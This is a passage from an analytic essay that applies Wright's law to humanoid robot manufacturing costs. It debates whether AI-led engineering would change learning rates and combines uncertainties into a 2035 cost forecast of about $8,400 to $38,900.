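The essay's middle assumption for the learning rate is therefore close to the average for past technologies. The extreme results come from applying it to a billionfold increase in production, which is about 30 doublings. The 41-year record for solar modules covers 18 doublings. Even the 14 percent rate estimated above would cut the doubling time from a year to about five days under the same method. The calculation also leaves out factories, machines and infrastructure, which the essay acknowledges could hold back growth if they get cheaper more slowly than robots.

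Readers of the essay debated whether AI would change the learning rate itself. One argued that a superintelligent AI should need fewer doublings than human engineers to halve the cost, because it would learn more from each experiment. One of the essay's writers replied that this would produce a single large saving, after which cost would fall at the same rate as before. Wright's law shows why. If AI learns k times as much from each robot, cost becomes

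C₁ × (k × y)^(−α) = k^(−α) × C₁ × y^(−α)

The factor k^(−α) lowers the whole curve but does not change α. With an exponent of 0.21, learning ten times as much from each robot would cut the cost by 38 percent, the same saving as 3.3 doublings of production. If AI produced this tenfold gain gradually over ten doublings, the measured learning rate would rise from 14 to 18 percent during that period, then return to 14.

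The reader answered that human engineers can stop finding improvements at a point where better engineers would continue. Engineers who understand physics well can also succeed on the first attempt at something others would achieve only after a thousand failures. The essay's writer agreed that AI could do better in such cases, and that a very large saving spread over many years might look like a permanently higher learning rate.

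In McNerney and colleagues' model, getting more trials out of each robot doesn't change the learning rate, which supports the writer's main point. The rate rises only if the product becomes less complex or cheaper versions of its parts become easier to find. AI engineers might do either, for example by designing joints that they can improve without changing the rest of the robot. A simpler design that halved the cost after 3 doublings of cumulative production instead of 4.6 would raise the rate from 14 to 21 percent.

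Faster production growth would also lower the measured learning rate. In the earlier example of a product with a 20 percent learning rate, half of the fall in cost came from outside progress over time. If cumulative production doubled every year instead of growing by 25 percent, each doubling would include less outside progress, and the measured rate would drop to about 14 percent. AI would have to make outside progress about three times as fast to keep the rate at 20 percent, and five times as fast to raise it to 25 percent.

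Physical tests also limit how quickly AI could learn. If a joint has to last 10,000 hours, testing it at normal loads takes 14 months. Testing a thousand joints at once makes the result more reliable but doesn't shorten the test. Engineers can shorten it with heavier loads, though this may cause failures that would not happen in normal use. If the total number of robots built doubled every six months, it would more than quadruple before makers learned whether the first joints lasted.

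Robots that build robots would lower costs, but mostly as a one-time saving. Assembly, overheads and other supply-chain costs make up about a third of the total in Roland Berger's forecast. If robots eliminated all of them, the saving would equal between two and three doublings at a 14 percent learning rate. RethinkX's larger claim requires robots to replace labour throughout the supply chain, including in mines and power plants. Denain and Rivière leave this possibility out of their forecasts because it would matter only after companies had deployed many capable robots.

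Other limits would slow production without changing the learning rate. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and at least two years in most Western countries. Readers of *The industrial explosion* point out that new mines often take more than a decade to plan and build, and that a solar panel needs one to four years to generate the energy used to make it. Another reader replied that the solar panel figure reflects current technology and that some living plants double their mass within days. These limits make 30 doublings within a few years much less likely.

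AI therefore justifies widening the upper end of the range more than raising its centre. A forecaster could reasonably assign somewhat more probability to learning rates above 25 percent than past products suggest. A central estimate of 30 percent or more would require evidence that AI had already made comparable machines cheaper at that rate.

### How many doublings to expect

Companies had made about 60,000 humanoids by September 2026, and the table shows how many doublings different production totals would represent.

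| Humanoids made in total | Doublings from 60,000 | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 3 | Sales stall after a few years of growth |
| 4 million | 6 | Output reaches 1.4 million a year in 2035, as Goldman Sachs forecast |
| 8 million | 7 | Somewhat faster growth |
| 100 million | 11 | Capable robots arrive soon and demand stays high |

Interesting Engineering reports that Goldman raised its forecast for annual humanoid sales in 2035 fourfold, or two doublings, to 1.4 million in one revision. Denain and Rivière consider a much faster path in which robots can do most manual work by the end of 2027. In that case, they think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Reducers are the main constraint, since current output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

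A more cautious speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human-like abilities to at least 100 million cost-effective robots, and he thinks such a prototype is not close.

Forecasts of robot production can be several times too high. Korus expected annual sales of industrial arms to grow from about 380,000 in 2017 to 3.4 million in 2025. Denain and Rivière put the 2025 figure at about 570,000, and Deloitte reports that annual sales have been flat at roughly 500,000 since 2021. Korus based his forecast on how strongly buyers had responded to earlier price cuts. The average price reported by the IFR fell steeply between 2017 and 2024, but sales grew much less than he expected.

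A reasonable estimate is seven doublings by the end of 2035, with a standard deviation of three. This gives a central total of about 8 million humanoids and a two-thirds chance that the total is between 1 million and 60 million.

### Combining the two uncertainties

With a starting cost of $50,000, the cost after n doublings is

cost = $50,000 × 2^(−α × n)

The starting figure is close to Bank of America's estimate of $35,000 for parts at the end of 2025, plus assembly and overheads at a third of the total. The cost halves α × n times, so with an exponent (α) of 0.21 and seven doublings (n), it halves 1.47 times and falls to about $18,000.

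Each source of uncertainty adds to the spread in the number of halvings:

- The learning rate adds 7 × 0.11 = 0.77.
- The number of doublings adds 0.21 × 3 = 0.63.
- The two together add a smaller term, 0.11 × 3 = 0.33, because an error in one matters more when the other is also high.
- Yearly shocks, such as changes in the price of copper or magnets, add about 0.35.

The figure for shocks comes from Lafond and colleagues' formula for forecast errors. In their data, cost typically deviates from Wright's law by about 7 percent a year, and part of one year's shock carries over into the next. After τ years, the variance in the natural logarithm of cost due to shocks is about 1.37 × 0.07² × τ. Over nine years, this gives a standard deviation of about 25 percent, or 0.35 halvings.

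Because variances add, the total spread is the square root of 0.77² + 0.63² + 0.33² + 0.35², which is 1.11 halvings. The table converts this spread to dollars.

| Uncertainty included | Spread in halvings | Range of costs in 2035 (about two-thirds chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate only | 0.77 | $10,600–$30,800 |
| Number of doublings only | 0.63 | $11,700–$27,900 |
| Yearly shocks only | 0.35 | $14,100–$23,100 |
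| All of them | 1.11 | $8,400–$38,900 |

These figures give roughly a one-in-five chance that the robot will cost less than $10,000 to make in 2035, and about a one-in-four chance that it will still cost more than $30,000.

Over seven doublings, the learning rate and the number of doublings add about equally to the uncertainty in the cost forecast. Over a longer period the learning rate dominates, because the effect of an error in it grows with every doubling. After 15 doublings, uncertainty about the learning rate alone would spread the forecast by a factor of about three in either direction (1.65 halvings).

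The calculation treats the learning rate and production growth as independent, but cheaper robots should sell better. If the learning rate and growth have a correlation of 0.5, the range widens to about $6,500–$40,000. The low end falls further than the high end rises, because fast learning and fast growth make each other more likely.

A single bell curve also hides the possibility of a stall. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that customers lose interest and production doubles only once more. The cost in 2035 would be about $43,000 if that happens and about $18,000 if growth continues. The weighted average is about $24,000, which is not the central forecast in either case. Giving the two forecasts separately, with the probability of each, is more useful.
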